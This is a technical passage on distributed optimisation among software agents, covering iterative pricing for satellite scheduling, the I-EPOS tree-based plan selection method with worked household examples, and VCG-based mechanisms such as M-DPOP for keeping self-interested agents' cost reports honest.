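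The top level knows nothing about the satellites' internal limits, so it may assign a satellite more than it can do. Each combination of a request $r$ and a satellite $a$ therefore has a price $\lambda_{r,a}$, which starts at zero. Let $z_{r,a}$ be 1 if the top level assigns the request to the satellite, and $y_{r,a}$ be 1 if the satellite can schedule it. The price changes by

$$\lambda_{r,a} \leftarrow \lambda_{r,a} + \alpha\,(z_{r,a} - y_{r,a})$$

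where $\alpha$ is now the step size. The price rises only when a satellite can't schedule a request it received. At the top level, assigning the request to that satellite is worth $1 - \lambda_{r,a}$, so a high price discourages the same assignment. The satellite's own scheduler gives the request a weight of $1 + \lambda_{r,a}$, so if the top level does assign it again, it takes priority.

For example, suppose satellite 1 passes Lima and Quito at the same time and can photograph only one, while satellite 2 can photograph only Quito. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first round might go as follows:

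| | Lima, satellite 1 | Quito, satellite 1 | Quito, satellite 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the top level | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assigned ($z$) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheduled ($y$) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New price | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value in the next round | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second round, the top level gives Quito to satellite 2. Both satellites can schedule their requests, so the process stops.

The simplest alternative is constraint generation, which forbids the top level from giving a satellite the same impossible set of requests again. Each constraint rules out very little. If a satellite can handle any 10 of 20 requests but no more, there are 167,960 sets of 11 that it can't complete.

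The researchers simulated 60 satellites, each with 125 GB of memory, and two ground stations. They created 20 problems by choosing six-hour periods within one week and requesting pictures of 634 large cities in the first half of the period, the second half or both. They ran each algorithm 20 times on each problem, with 25 rounds of assignment and scheduling per run. The best version of each method gave these averages:

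| Method | Requests fulfilled | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood stochastic search | 87.0% | 84,180 |
| Constraint generation, with MGM-2 | 86.7% | 696,087 |
| Iterative pricing, with regret matching | 99.2% | 1,331,750 |

Iterative pricing left fewer than 1% of requests unfulfilled, compared with about 13% for the other methods, but it sent almost 16 times as many messages as neighbourhood stochastic search, an older method. The researchers recommend neighbourhood stochastic search when message volume matters most. Constraint generation sent about eight times as many messages as neighbourhood stochastic search and fulfilled slightly fewer requests, so it offers little advantage here.

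The result also depended on the algorithm. With iterative pricing, all the regret-matching algorithms fulfilled more than 90% of requests, but DSA-C, MGM-2 and the other established algorithms didn't reach 90%. The best version kept separate regrets for different combinations of the neighbours' choices. The step size had a large effect on most algorithms, and the reported results use the best setting for each, so an operator who hasn't tuned it could do noticeably worse.

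Zilberstein and colleagues call the method a "coordination heuristic", and it does not guarantee an optimal schedule. Its prices never fall, unlike Hirayama's. If another satellite later takes over Lima, satellite 1 could photograph Quito, but its price of 0.5 for Quito would remain. Once a satellite's price for a request exceeds 1, the top level will leave the request unassigned rather than give it to that satellite, so the process can stop with requests unfulfilled even if a better schedule exists.

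The 99.2% result is close to optimal, because no schedule can fulfil more than 100% of requests. If the satellites had far more requests than they could handle, the percentage alone wouldn't show how good a schedule was. The team hopes to use the method on a NASA mission that will test similar scenarios in orbit in 2027.

### Recognising a problem that splits well

Before building anything elaborate, a modeller can test a proposed split by solving each part as if the connections didn't exist, combining the answers, and adding up the costs of the connections in that combined answer. If no cost is negative, the optimum can't be lower than the sum of the parts' costs, so the combined answer is above the optimum by at most the total cost of the connections.

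The five households fail this test. If A and B form one part and C, D and E the other, the parts cost 0 and 8. One combination puts A, C and D in the earlier hour and B and E in the later, at a total cost of 44. This is only 2 above the optimum, but the test shows just that the optimum lies between 8 and 44.

The 40 households on five transformers from the earlier section split much better. Each group of eight has $10^8$ joint choices, which a program can check in a fraction of a second if the households are willing to reveal their costs. If one household in each group shares a cost with a household in the next group, the program can still find the exact answer by repeating the calculation for each plan of the linking households and passing on a small table.

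Prices work best when each agent is small compared with the shared limit. Suppose the only limit is on the load in the earlier hour. At the best price, at most one household would need to divide its load between the two hours, and moving its whole load to the later hour adds at most that household's discomfort. The gap is therefore no larger than one household's discomfort, which is a large share of the total for five households but usually a very small share for a thousand. With many limits, more households may need to divide their loads.

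Splitting a problem also works better when agents can replace one another. When one satellite can't photograph a city, another often can, so a price can redirect the request to it. If only one satellite can see each city, there is nothing to decide at the top level, and only the satellites' own schedulers can improve the results.

A squared penalty on the agents' total load usually makes a problem hard to split, because any grouping leaves many connections between groups. But the penalty depends only on the sum of the agents' plans, so agents can pass sums up a tree without listing every combination of plans.

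## Selecting plans among thousands of agents

A squared cost on the total makes every household a neighbour of every other, so algorithms that work through neighbours need enormous tables or numbers of messages. But a household choosing its own plan needs to know only the others' combined use, which it can get from the total. If the current total is $g$ and the household switches from plan $p$ to plan $p'$, the new total is $g - p + p'$, whatever plans make up the rest of $g$. With hourly plans, $g$ is a list of 24 numbers, however many households there are.

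Algorithms built for plan selection therefore pass sums instead of tables. The agents form a tree, and each agent adds its own plan to the sums it receives from below, so the agent at the top (the root) gets the total. Unlike in the pseudo-trees of Adopt and DPOP, agents in different branches of this tree share a cost function, so two branches can each correct the same imbalance and together overshoot.

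### How I-EPOS works

Pournaras, Pilgerstorfer and Asikis (2018), in *Decentralized Collective Learning for Self-managed Sharing Economies*, describe I-EPOS (Iterative Economic Planning and Optimized Selections), which handles this problem by letting agents reject changes from below. Each agent remembers the last total, its own plan and the last sum from each child's branch. An iteration then has three steps:

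1. **Accepting or rejecting.** Starting from the bottom, each child sends its parent a proposed new sum for its branch. The parent works out the change $\Delta_c$ from each child $c$ and tries every combination of accepting ($o_c = 1$) and rejecting ($o_c = 0$). It keeps the one that minimises $f\big(g + \sum_c o_c \Delta_c\big)$, where $f$ is the cost of a total.
2. **Choosing a plan.** The parent adds the accepted changes to the last total and picks its own best plan. It then sends the new sum for its branch to its own parent.
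3. **Confirming.** The root's decisions are final. The new total travels down the tree, along with a decision for each branch. A change stands only if every agent above it accepted it. Otherwise the agent goes back to its previous plan.

In the first iteration there is no earlier total, so each agent chooses a plan using only the sum from the agents below it. There is also no earlier plan to return to, so the agent's parent accepts the choice.

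### Two iterations with the five households

Suppose E is the root, C and D are its children, and A and B are the children of D. The households consider only the grid cost. A and B know of no other loads, so they choose at random, and both pick the earlier hour. D receives (3, 0) from each, chooses the later hour and sends (6, 2). C also chooses at random and sends (2, 0). E receives total loads of 8 and 2 and chooses the later hour, so the first iteration ends with loads of 8 and 4 and a cost of 8.

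The second iteration goes as follows:

| Household | What it works out | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Moving would give 5 and 7, at a cost of 2 | Proposes to move |
| B | The same | Proposes to move |
| D | Accepting A or B costs 2, but accepting both costs 32 | Accepts A at random and stays in the later hour |
| C | Moving would give 6 and 6, at a cost of 0 | Proposes to move |
| E | D's branch gives a cost of 2, C's move 0, both together 18 | Accepts C, rejects D's branch and stays in the later hour |

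On the way down, D learns that E has rejected its branch and tells A, so A returns to the earlier hour. A and B now share the earlier hour and the other three share the later one, which is optimal for the grid.

This run was lucky, because if A and B had picked different hours at the start, the first iteration would have ended at 7 and 5, where local search also gets stuck. Later iterations couldn't have fixed this, because A and B would never propose to move, and moving loads of 2 can't turn 7 into 6.

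### What an iteration costs and what the method gives up

An agent with $c$ children and $k$ plans evaluates the cost function $2^c + k$ times per iteration, so a household with ten plans in a binary tree makes 14 evaluations. The $2^c$ term grows exponentially with the number of children, and Pournaras and colleagues found that having more than two children hardly improved the result.

In each iteration, every link in the tree carries one sum up and one total down, which makes 1,998 messages for 1,000 agents. One round of MGM among 1,000 households that are all neighbours needs a thousand times as many. A plan with 144 entries of 8 bytes each takes 1.15 kB, so 40 iterations over the tree generate about 92 MB of traffic across the whole network. A balanced binary tree of 1,000 agents has ten levels, so information crosses at most nine links in each direction.

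In exchange, the agents give up any guarantee of an optimal answer and any bound on their error. They keep MGM's guarantee that the shared cost never rises, because the root can always reject every change. If there are no ties and the agents minimise only the shared cost, they also stop at a 1-optimal choice, because any agent that could lower the cost alone would propose to do so, and the agents above it would reject the proposal only for something at least as good.

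The sums don't hide every agent's plan, because a leaf has no agents below it and so sends only its own plan. About half the agents in a balanced binary tree are leaves. In the example, D sees exactly what A and B intend to use. Pournaras and colleagues suggest adding encryption or random noise to protect the plans further.

### Sharing everything instead

COHDA, which Christian Hinrichs and colleagues introduced in 2013, lets agents form any connected network, not just a tree, and work without waiting for one another. Each agent keeps a list of the plans that everyone has selected, as far as it knows, with a counter that shows which entry for each agent is newest. Neighbours exchange their lists, merge them and choose their plans again.

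This makes COHDA more flexible, but a complete list for 1,000 agents with 144-entry plans takes about 1.15 MB, a thousand times the size of an I-EPOS message. Every agent also learns every other agent's selected plan. In a test by Pournaras and colleagues, who developed I-EPOS, the two methods eventually found solutions of about the same quality, but I-EPOS used less computation and much less communication. They ran COHDA on a tree, so the test doesn't show how it performs on networks where a tree would be hard to maintain.

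I-EPOS was also compared with its predecessor, EPOS, which makes a single pass and lets parents choose their children's plans by trying all combinations. Adding this search to I-EPOS cut the average cost after one iteration from 480 to 300, but after all the iterations the cost was 3.3, compared with 3.2 without it. Repeated iterations seem to make the more computationally demanding search unnecessary.

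### Results for electricity, bicycles and traffic

The standard artificial test has 1,000 agents with 16 plans each, and every plan is a list of 100 random numbers. The aim is to choose one plan per agent so that the sum of the chosen plans has the lowest variance. Choosing plans at random gives a variance of about 1,000, and I-EPOS reduced this to 3.2 in 30 iterations. Most of the improvement came early, and stopping when the variance no longer fell would have ended the run after about 14 iterations. In tests with up to 8,192 agents, the number of iterations levelled off at around 15.

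Pournaras and colleagues then used electricity readings from 1,000 homes. Each home had 13 plans: its measured use and 12 copies shifted by up to 30 minutes earlier or later. I-EPOS lowered the morning peak from 935 to 792 kW (15%) in 26 iterations and the evening peak from 802 to 713 kW (11%) in 38. The shifts are small, but each one moves all of a home's electricity use by the same amount, including that of appliances nobody would think of rescheduling.

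For 1,000 users of a bicycle-sharing scheme, the variance across stations fell from about 230 to 0.58 in 15 iterations. Each user's plans were the trips they had made between 8 and 10 on weekday mornings, so an alternative plan could take someone to a different destination, which a person on the way to work would probably refuse. The researchers measured how likely each user was to make each trip, and found that halving the average likelihood allowed the variance to fall by a factor of more than 100.

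Balancing the total may also fail to produce the result people want. *Decentralized Optimization of Vehicle Route Planning* simulated between 8,000 and 14,000 cars in Manhattan, Duluth, Annapolis and Boulder. Each car had three routes, and the shared cost was the variance of street use. When the cars ignored their own preferences and minimised only the shared cost, traffic became more even in all four places, but trips became faster only in Manhattan and Duluth. That gain in speed disappeared when the cars gave their own preferences a weight of just 0.1.

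The researchers suspected that spreading cars out helps only when roads are congested, since otherwise it just sends people on detours. A smaller simulation of the German town of Eichstätt supports this. Once there were more than 400 or 500 cars, the balanced routes were consistently faster.

### How close the answers are to optimal

Nobody can list every joint choice for 1,000 agents, so Pournaras and colleagues checked I-EPOS on problems with $4^{10} = 2^{20}$ joint choices, or about a million. They ranked its answer among all of them:

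| Data | Rank with 10 agents, 4 plans each | Rank with 20 agents, 2 plans each |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 44 | 1 |
| Bicycles | 5,778 | 8 |
| Electricity, morning | 13,977 | 49 |
| Electricity, evening | 35,139 | 1 |

The results for 20 agents are excellent, but those for ten are less impressive than they look. Rank 35,139 is in the top 3.4%, and the best of 30 random joint choices would do about as well on average. Ranks also don't show how far an answer falls short of the optimum.

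Variance can't be negative, so the optimum can be at most 3.2 below the result for the large artificial problem and at most 0.58 below the result for the large bicycle problem. Both gaps are tiny compared with the starting variances of 1,000 and 230. Large populations seem to make this kind of problem easier, because more combinations of plans give more ways to cancel out an imbalance.

### How much an agent's place in the tree matters

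Agents near the bottom of the tree choose with little information in the first iteration, and those above adjust to them, so agents' positions can affect the result. In the five-household example, if A and B, which have loads of 3, are both leaves, the households reach loads of 6 and 6 half the time. If one is a leaf and the other is its parent, the households never reach those loads, because the parent always ends up in the opposite hour. The average over all ten placements of A and B is 27.5%.

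Nikolić and Pournaras studied this effect by placing 1,000 agents in the tree in a million random ways for each dataset. The final cost of the best placement was 59% lower than that of the worst on the artificial data, 71% lower on the electricity data and 65% lower on the bicycle data. Most placements differed much less, because the costs followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of roughly 9% to 13% of the mean.

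They also sorted the agents by each of 62 measures of their plans, in ascending and descending order. They reasoned that agents with unusually large or erratic plans belong near the bottom, where many agents above them can still compensate. Some orders did consistently well. The best reached about the 5th percentile of the random placements, while its reverse was near the 73rd. The best order used a technical measure based on sine waves, so it isn't obvious what an operator should look for in a new problem.

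The better of two strategies for moving agents during a run improved the final cost by an average of 11% on the artificial data, but changed it by less than 1% on the other two datasets. It helped most when the starting placement was poor. A simpler option is to run I-EPOS with ten random placements and keep the best result. Given the bell curves, this should cut the cost by roughly 13% to 20% compared with a single run, but it needs ten times as many messages.

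### Enforcing hard limits

In 2023, Majumdar and colleagues extended I-EPOS to enforce hard limits on the total. This is easy from the second iteration, because every agent has the last total and can discard any plan that would break a limit. If the last total was within the limits, the agents can always return to it.

The first iteration is the weak point. As described earlier, each agent then picks the plan that leaves the most room under the limits. If $u_h$ is an upper limit on entry $h$ and $l_h$ a lower limit, the agent gives plan $p$ a score of

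$$\sum_h (u_h - p_h) + \sum_h (p_h - l_h)$$

where each sum covers the entries that have a limit of that kind. If the resulting total breaks a limit, the agents rearrange the tree and try again.

This score sometimes can't distinguish between an agent's plans. If both hours have an upper limit of 7, household A scores (7 − 3) + 7 = 11 for either plan. An agent's plans always tie if every entry has an upper limit and the plans all use the same amount of electricity. If an entry has both an upper and a lower limit, $p_h$ cancels out. When all its plans tie, an agent chooses at random and relies on retries, which may partly explain why the limits often failed in the tests described earlier.

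The researchers also measured how limiting discomfort affects efficiency. They first ran the agents without limits, then again with mean discomfort capped at the level reached in the first run. The result was usually less efficient, as if the agents had become more selfish. To make up for this, households would have had to be 44% more altruistic on average, and cyclists to give up almost all concern for their own comfort. Drones, which had far more plans, did better with the cap.

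### Learning what to do over repeated rounds

I-EPOS optimises one round at a time, but a choice made in one round can affect what is possible in later ones. A drone that flies to a quiet district now may be in the right place when traffic builds up there later. *Optimization without Future Compromises?* (Qin and Pournaras, 2025) adds a layer of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error which actions lead to high rewards over time.

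Learning to choose among all the plans directly would take too long, so in the HRCL method an agent's learned policy makes two broader decisions in each period. It picks a group of plans, such as those with low discomfort, and how much weight to give the agent's own comfort. The agents then select plans from their chosen groups through 20 upward and downward passes in a tree, as in I-EPOS.

The main test had 40 agents with 32 plans each over 16 periods. The agents had to match a target, and whatever they missed in one period carried over to the next. All costs in the table are normalised, and the last column is the average of the first two:

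| Method | Inefficiency | Discomfort | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-based selection alone | 0.259 | 0.272 | 0.266 |
| Reinforcement learning alone (MAPPO) | 0.311 | 0.236 | 0.273 |
| Central solver (OR-Tools) | 0.213 | 0.252 | 0.232 |
| HRCL | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.186 |

HRCL's combined cost was 30% lower than that of tree-based selection alone and 20% lower than the central solver's. The solver's result was not necessarily optimal, because it had a two-hour limit and no strategy for looking ahead. A version of HRCL that learned only the comfort weights shows why looking ahead helps. Its agents learned to be selfish in the early periods and altruistic later, when they could still make up the shortfall.

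In a simulation with 16 drones, a version that grouped plans by direction of flight detected 67% of vehicles, compared with 30% for tree-based selection alone. With 160 households over 16 days, HRCL lowered the highest peak by a further 13.8 kW.

The largest of these tests had 200 agents, far fewer than the thousands that I-EPOS can handle. HRCL is also only partly decentralised, because although the agents run on their own after training, a central server has access to all their observations during it. Qin and Pournaras list fully decentralised training as future work.

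### Making the result fairer

The original I-EPOS could balance inefficiency against discomfort, but the agents measured unfairness only after they had finished. In July 2026, Nikolić and colleagues made it part of what they minimise. Along with the sum of plans, each agent sends up two numbers for its branch, the sum of discomforts $k$ and the sum of squared discomforts $K$. Once these cover all $N$ agents, the unfairness is

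$$U = \sqrt{\frac{K}{N} - \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^2}$$

When A and B use the later hour, only A minds, so $k = K = 1$ and $U = \sqrt{0.2 - 0.04} = 0.4$. To judge a proposed change, an agent adds the changes in $k$ and $K$ to the last totals, as it does with the plans. These two extra numbers add very little to a plan with 144 entries.

The same two sums give other measures of fairness, such as Jain's index, $k^2/(NK)$, which is 1 when everyone has the same discomfort and $1/N$ when one agent bears all of it. The choice of measure can change which plan counts as fairer. If C, D and E use the later hour instead, C and D both mind. The standard deviation then rises to 0.49, which counts as less fair, but Jain's index rises from 0.2 to 0.4, which counts as fairer.

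On artificial, electricity and bicycle data with 1,000 agents each, inefficiency, discomfort and unfairness all settled within 35 iterations. With equal weight on inefficiency and unfairness, unfairness fell sharply for electricity and barely changed for the other two. The fall may be less beneficial than it appears, because this test put no weight on discomfort. In the electricity data, every alternative to a household's original plan has a discomfort close to 1. Unfairness, measured as the standard deviation of discomfort, is about 0.29 if a tenth of households keep their original plan. It drops to about 0.02 if they all give it up, although no household's discomfort falls.

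Nikolić and colleagues map the trade-off between the three costs but don't give a single figure for the efficiency lost to fairness. For the five households, complete fairness raises the grid cost from 0 to 2, because A, C and D must then all use the earlier hour.

### Weaknesses of the method and the evidence

The tree makes I-EPOS fast but fragile. If one of the root's two children loses its connection, nearly half the agents are cut off from the root. A parent also has to wait for all its children, so one slow device can delay every agent above it. Agents can rebuild a tree without central help, but Pournaras and colleagues didn't study how failures affect the quality of the result. Their agents also follow the procedure honestly, and a parent that rejected its children's changes for its own benefit would be hard to catch.

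Almost all the evidence comes from simulated agents replaying recorded data. Fanitabasi, Gaere and Pournaras (2020), in *A Self-Integration Testbed for Decentralized Socio-technical Systems*, went further by running I-EPOS and a monitoring service as live software for several weeks. The system handled agents joining or leaving over 80,000 times and about 100 million messages. This is good evidence that the software is robust, but little evidence about whether residents would accept the plans it chose for them.

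The comparisons with other algorithms are also limited. The studies mostly compare I-EPOS with COHDA, simple greedy choice and its own predecessor, and leave out DSA, MGM and Max-Sum. Nikolić and Pournaras exclude DPOP and BnB-ADOPT on the grounds that these algorithms need "universal access to agents' information". Both normally need much less, although the objection is partly valid when the graph is complete.

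DSA would be the most useful comparison for I-EPOS. Its agents need only the current total to find their best plan, and I-EPOS's tree could deliver that total with the same number of messages. Each agent would then switch to that plan with a small probability, with no accept-and-reject step. Until someone runs that test, it is hard to tell how much of I-EPOS's success comes from that step and how much from passing sums around a tree.

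## Getting self-interested agents to report honestly and follow the procedure

The algorithms described so far assume that each agent reports its costs truthfully, and many also rely on agents to pass on one another's information. An agent that wants a particular outcome can misreport its costs or alter the information it passes on. The standard remedy from economics is to charge each agent for the harm its preferences cause to the others. This works when the agents can compute an exact optimum, but much less well otherwise.

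### How an agent manipulates an ordinary algorithm

Suppose three colleagues, Anna, Ben and Carla, have to schedule a meeting for 10:00 or 14:00. Anna values 10:00 at 5, Ben values 14:00 at 3, and Carla values 14:00 at 1. Each values the other time at 0. The best choice is 10:00, which has a total value of 5, compared with 4 for 14:00.

Their software runs DPOP, which sends tables up a tree and choices back down. Carla is at the bottom, Ben in the middle and Anna at the top. Each table gives the value of 10:00, then of 14:00:

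| | Carla to Ben | Ben to Anna | Totals at Anna | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | (0, 1) | (0, 4) | (5, 4) | 10:00 |
| Ben claims a value of 10 | (0, 1) | (0, 11) | (5, 11) | 14:00 |
| Ben changes Carla's 1 to a 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 6) | (5, 6) | 14:00 |

Anna receives only sums, so she can't tell whether Ben has lied about himself, lied about Carla or told the truth. *M-DPOP* describes a third way to lie, which arises as agents pass decisions down the tree. An agent can falsely tell a colleague that another meeting has already taken the 9:00 slot, so this one must be later.

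Other algorithms have similar weaknesses, as when household A kept its preferred hour in MGM by reporting a gain of zero.

### Paying for the harm to others

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, named after three economists who developed them between 1961 and 1973, remove the gain from lying about preferences. In the basic version, agents report their values to a central authority, which picks the joint choice $x^*$ with the highest reported total. For each agent $i$, it also finds the choice $x^{-i}$ that would have been best if it had ignored $i$'s preferences. Agent $i$ then pays

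$$t_i = \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x^{-i}) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x^*)$$

where $v_j$ is the value that agent $j$ reported. The payment is what the others lose because $i$'s preferences counted.

If everyone is honest, the meeting is at 10:00. Without Anna, it would be at 14:00, which is worth 4 to Ben and Carla, so Anna pays 4 and has a net benefit of 1. Ben and Carla don't change the result, so they pay nothing.

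Now suppose Ben claims that 14:00 is worth 10 to him. The meeting moves to 14:00. Without Ben, the others would have had a total of 5, and now they have only Carla's 1, so Ben pays 4 for something worth 3 to him. A smaller lie wouldn't help, because any claim above 4 still moves the meeting and makes him pay 4, and any claim below 4 changes nothing for him.

This works in general because agent $i$'s true value minus its payment equals the true value of $x^*$ to agent $i$, plus the reported value of $x^*$ to everyone else, minus a number that $i$'s report can't affect. Agent $i$ therefore wants the authority to choose whatever maximises that total, which the authority will do if $i$ reports truthfully. In effect, the payments make every agent count everyone's reported costs as its own, as in a potential game.

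The same rule stops household A from overstating its discomfort. This example assumes that the grid operator bears the grid cost and reports it truthfully. If the algorithm ignored A's preferences, A and B would use the later hour, at no cost to the others.

| Discomfort A reports | Who uses the later hour | Cost to the others | A pays | A's true discomfort | A's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
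| 1 (the truth) | A, B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | C, D, E or B, E | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A is better off telling the truth, but gets no compensation for accepting the later hour. VCG guarantees only that an honest agent is no worse off than if the others had ignored its preferences. A household that could opt out and use the earlier hour might still do so.

VCG also restricts what the agents can optimise. According to *M-DPOP*, if preferences can take any form, the only rules that make honesty each agent's best policy are essentially those that maximise a sum of the agents' values. The sum can give agents fixed weights and include a fixed term such as the grid cost. Unfairness, measured as the standard deviation of discomfort, isn't a sum of this kind, so VCG payments can't make honesty each agent's best policy in a procedure that minimises it.

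### Removing the central authority

VCG needs a central authority that collects every report and solves the whole problem. In M-DPOP, the agents do both jobs, and the only central party is a bank that collects the payments.

This creates a new way to cheat. Anna's payment depends on what Ben and Carla would have chosen without her. If she relays messages while they work this out, she can make their answer 10:00, which reduces her payment from 4 to zero.

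The simplest version of M-DPOP prevents this by running DPOP once with everyone and then once more without each agent in turn. In the run without Anna, Ben and Carla build a new tree that leaves her out and ignore anything she sends. Each then compares the two results and tells the bank how much worse off they are with Anna included. Ben reports 3 and Carla reports 1, so the bank charges Anna 4. Neither needs any information about the other's preferences to calculate this figure.

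For 100 agents, this means solving 101 problems, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. The full version of M-DPOP saves much of this work by reusing tables from the first run. A table is safe to reuse if the excluded agent had no part in producing it. In the meeting example, Carla's table is still valid when the group solves the problem without Anna, because Carla is below Anna in the tree. When the group solves it without Carla, Ben has to recompute his table. The agents also keep each new tree as close as possible to the original so that more tables remain valid.

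How much they can reuse depends on the graph. *M-DPOP* reports tests on scheduling meetings for an organisation with a hierarchy of departments, where most meetings were within one department. Reuse increased with the number of agents, reaching 87% of the extra work. With 100 agents, M-DPOP sent almost ten times fewer messages than the simple version.

The second test was an auction of 50 goods, in which each agent bid for a random set of three. With 5 agents, hardly any bids overlapped, so the agents could reuse nearly everything. With 40 agents, they could reuse only about 20%. In a dense graph the tree is close to a chain, and removing an agent near the bottom invalidates every table above it. Households that share a grid cost have the same problem.

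Other complete algorithms can use the same payments if the agents are willing to solve every extra problem from scratch. Adopt saves memory by not storing the results that M-DPOP reuses. In OptAPO, a mediator may have solved most of the problem, and the other agents have to discard that work when they compute the mediator's payment.

### Why everyone else has to comply

With a central authority, honesty is an agent's best policy whatever the others do. M-DPOP guarantees only an ex post Nash equilibrium, in which following the procedure is best for each agent whatever the others' preferences are, provided that the others follow it too. The guarantee has to be weaker because the other agents do the calculations that determine each agent's payment, and if they get these wrong, the payment no longer reflects the harm that agent causes them.

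Carla, for example, could tell the bank that Anna cost her 3 instead of 1. Anna would then pay 6 for a meeting time that is worth 5 to her. The lie doesn't affect Carla's own payment, so she has no selfish reason to tell it or to avoid it. *M-DPOP* assumes that agents are "rational but helpful", meaning they depart from the procedure only if they gain by it. This seems reasonable for colleagues, but less so for airlines competing for landing slots, one of the paper's examples.

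Groups can also manipulate VCG payments, even with a central authority. If Ben and Carla each claim that 14:00 is worth 6, the meeting moves to 14:00, and it would still be then if either of them had been absent. Neither appears to have harmed anyone, so both pay nothing. Ben could do the same alone by registering twice, so M-DPOP needs an outside way to ensure that each participant has only one identity.

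The bank must also be trustworthy and have a secure line to every agent, and something must stop an unhappy agent from ignoring the result. M-DPOP assumes that disagreement would be disastrous for everyone, as when people turn up to the same meeting at different times. A household that can switch on its oven whenever it likes is harder to hold to a decision, and the grid operator would probably have to check its meter.

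### Returning the money

In the meeting example, the best choice produces a value of 5, of which 4 goes to the bank. The losses in *M-DPOP*'s scheduling tests were smaller, but they reached 35% of the total value and grew with the size of the problem. In a company, employees could make the payments in an artificial currency that they receive each week. For households paying real money, a loss of this size could outweigh the benefit of coordinating.

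The money an agent gets back must not depend on what it reports. Sharing the money equally breaks this rule and makes lying profitable again. If the bank returned a third of Anna's 4 to each person, Ben would receive 1.33. By claiming that 14:00 is worth 3.9 to him, he would raise Anna's payment to 4.9 without changing the time, and his share would rise to 1.63.

One way to keep the payments in the group is to pick an agent at random, ignore its preferences and give it everything the others pay. If the group draws Ben, only Carla's preferences are weighed against Anna's, so the meeting stays at 10:00 and Anna pays Ben 1. If it draws Carla, the meeting also stays at 10:00 and Anna pays Carla 3. If it draws Anna, the meeting moves to 14:00 and nobody pays. The average total value is (5 + 5 + 4)/3 = 4.67, all of which stays in the group. Ordinary VCG leaves only 1, so in this example keeping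 the money more than makes up for a slightly worse decision.

*BB-M-DPOP* (2007) uses the structure of the problem to return payments to the agents while still finding the optimal solution. In tests with more than ten agents, it always returned over 80% of the money, and sometimes all of it. A second version always returns all the money, but it doesn't guarantee an optimal solution because it limits each agent's influence to one area of the problem.

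### Why an approximate solver makes lying profitable again

The argument for honesty depends on the solver finding the best joint choice for the reports it receives. Such a solver is rarely available for large DCOPs, and the argument fails if an approximate solver is used with the same payment formula.

Suppose the five households use MGM and start with A, C and D in the earlier hour and B and E in the later one. The search is stuck there at a total cost of 2, all of it from the grid. The optimum, with A and B in the later hour, has a total cost of 1.

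Household A can reach it by lying. If A claims that using the earlier hour would cost it 10, moving appears to benefit A, so A moves and the grid cost rises to 8. E then moves the other way, which brings the grid cost down to 0. Without A's preferences, the search would have stopped where it started, at a cost of 2 to the others. The others now have no costs, so the formula sets A's payment at −2, meaning A receives 2. After subtracting its discomfort of 1, A is better off by 1 than if it had told the truth.

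This lie also helped the group. Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, point out that under VCG payments an agent's only reason to lie is to help the algorithm find a better answer. But each agent has to guess how the algorithm will behave and what the others will report. If several households try to push the search in different directions at once, the result could be much worse than if they had all been honest.

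A more accurate solver doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to lie. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan, 2014) gives an example in which two bidders want two identical items, and each values one item at 1.9 and two at 3.1. The best allocation is one each, for a total value of 3.8. To save time, the solver rounds the values down to 1 and 3, so it gives both items to one bidder. That bidder pays 3.1, the value the other would have got from both items, and gains nothing. If one bidder instead claims that a single item is worth 3, the solver splits the items, and the liar pays 1.2 for an item worth 1.9, gaining 0.7. An algorithm for selling identical items uses this kind of rounding and can come as close to the optimum as the user likes.

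Nisan and Ronen prove that such cases are almost unavoidable when an algorithm uses the VCG formula with an inexact solver and still makes honest reporting each agent's best strategy. In auctions of several different items, any such algorithm sometimes fails to give an item to the only bidder who wants it. In a family of cost problems, which includes choosing network links to carry a broadcast, the algorithm's answer can be arbitrarily far from optimal.

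The argument for network links starts by supposing that the algorithm chooses a set of links that isn't the cheapest, and that the cost of a link outside the cheapest set then rises. If this made the algorithm switch to the cheapest set, the link's owner would have gained by claiming the higher cost from the start, because under VCG each owner benefits from a lower total. An algorithm that gives owners no reason to lie therefore can't switch. Raising the costs of all the links outside the cheapest set in turn can make the algorithm's choice arbitrarily expensive, while the cheapest set still costs the same.

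This proof assumes that costs can grow without limit and concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out good honest approximations on typical problems with bounded costs. But adding VCG payments to a solver designed without considering incentives, such as DSA or Max-Sum, is unlikely to keep agents honest.

### Restricting the choices in advance

One way to keep agents reporting honestly is to limit the search to a shorter list of joint choices, which the designer fixes before anyone reports. The solver then finds the exact optimum on that list. The VCG argument still holds, because no report can lead to a choice outside the list.

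For example, 1,000 households could form 20 blocs of 50, with each bloc assigned to one of two hours. That gives $2^{20}$ joint choices, or about a million. Solving the problem once with everyone and once without each household takes about a billion checks, which a computer can do quickly. But households that hate the later hour share a bloc with households that don't mind it, and all of them have to move together. The designer can't fix this by grouping households by reported discomfort, since they could then lie to get into a better bloc. Large neighbourhood search has the same problem if it uses the agents' reports to decide which variables to free.

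For auctions of identical items, Nisan describes a list of allocations that is proven to include one worth at least half of the optimum. With $n$ bidders, the seller divides the items into $n^2$ equal bundles and sells only whole bundles. The proof starts from the optimal allocation. If the bidder with the most items accounts for at least half of the value, giving that bidder everything is enough. Otherwise, the other bidders account for more than half, and the seller can use that bidder's items to round their shares up to whole bundles.

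Dobzinski and Nisan (2006) prove in *Approximations by Computationally-Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms* that no fast method based on VCG payments can guarantee more than half of the full value in these auctions. But a fast algorithm that doesn't have to make agents report honestly can get arbitrarily close to the full value.

### Letting agents test their lies openly

Nisan and Ronen also propose a "second chance" mechanism. An agent can submit an appeal along with its report, suggesting different inputs for the solver. The mechanism runs the solver on both the original reports and the suggested inputs, then keeps whichever result is better according to the original reports.

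In the MGM example, household A could report its true discomfort and suggest running the search as if it preferred the later hour. The search would find the choice with a total cost of 1, and the mechanism would keep it. A would get the same benefit as it would from lying, without the risk that the lie makes things worse.

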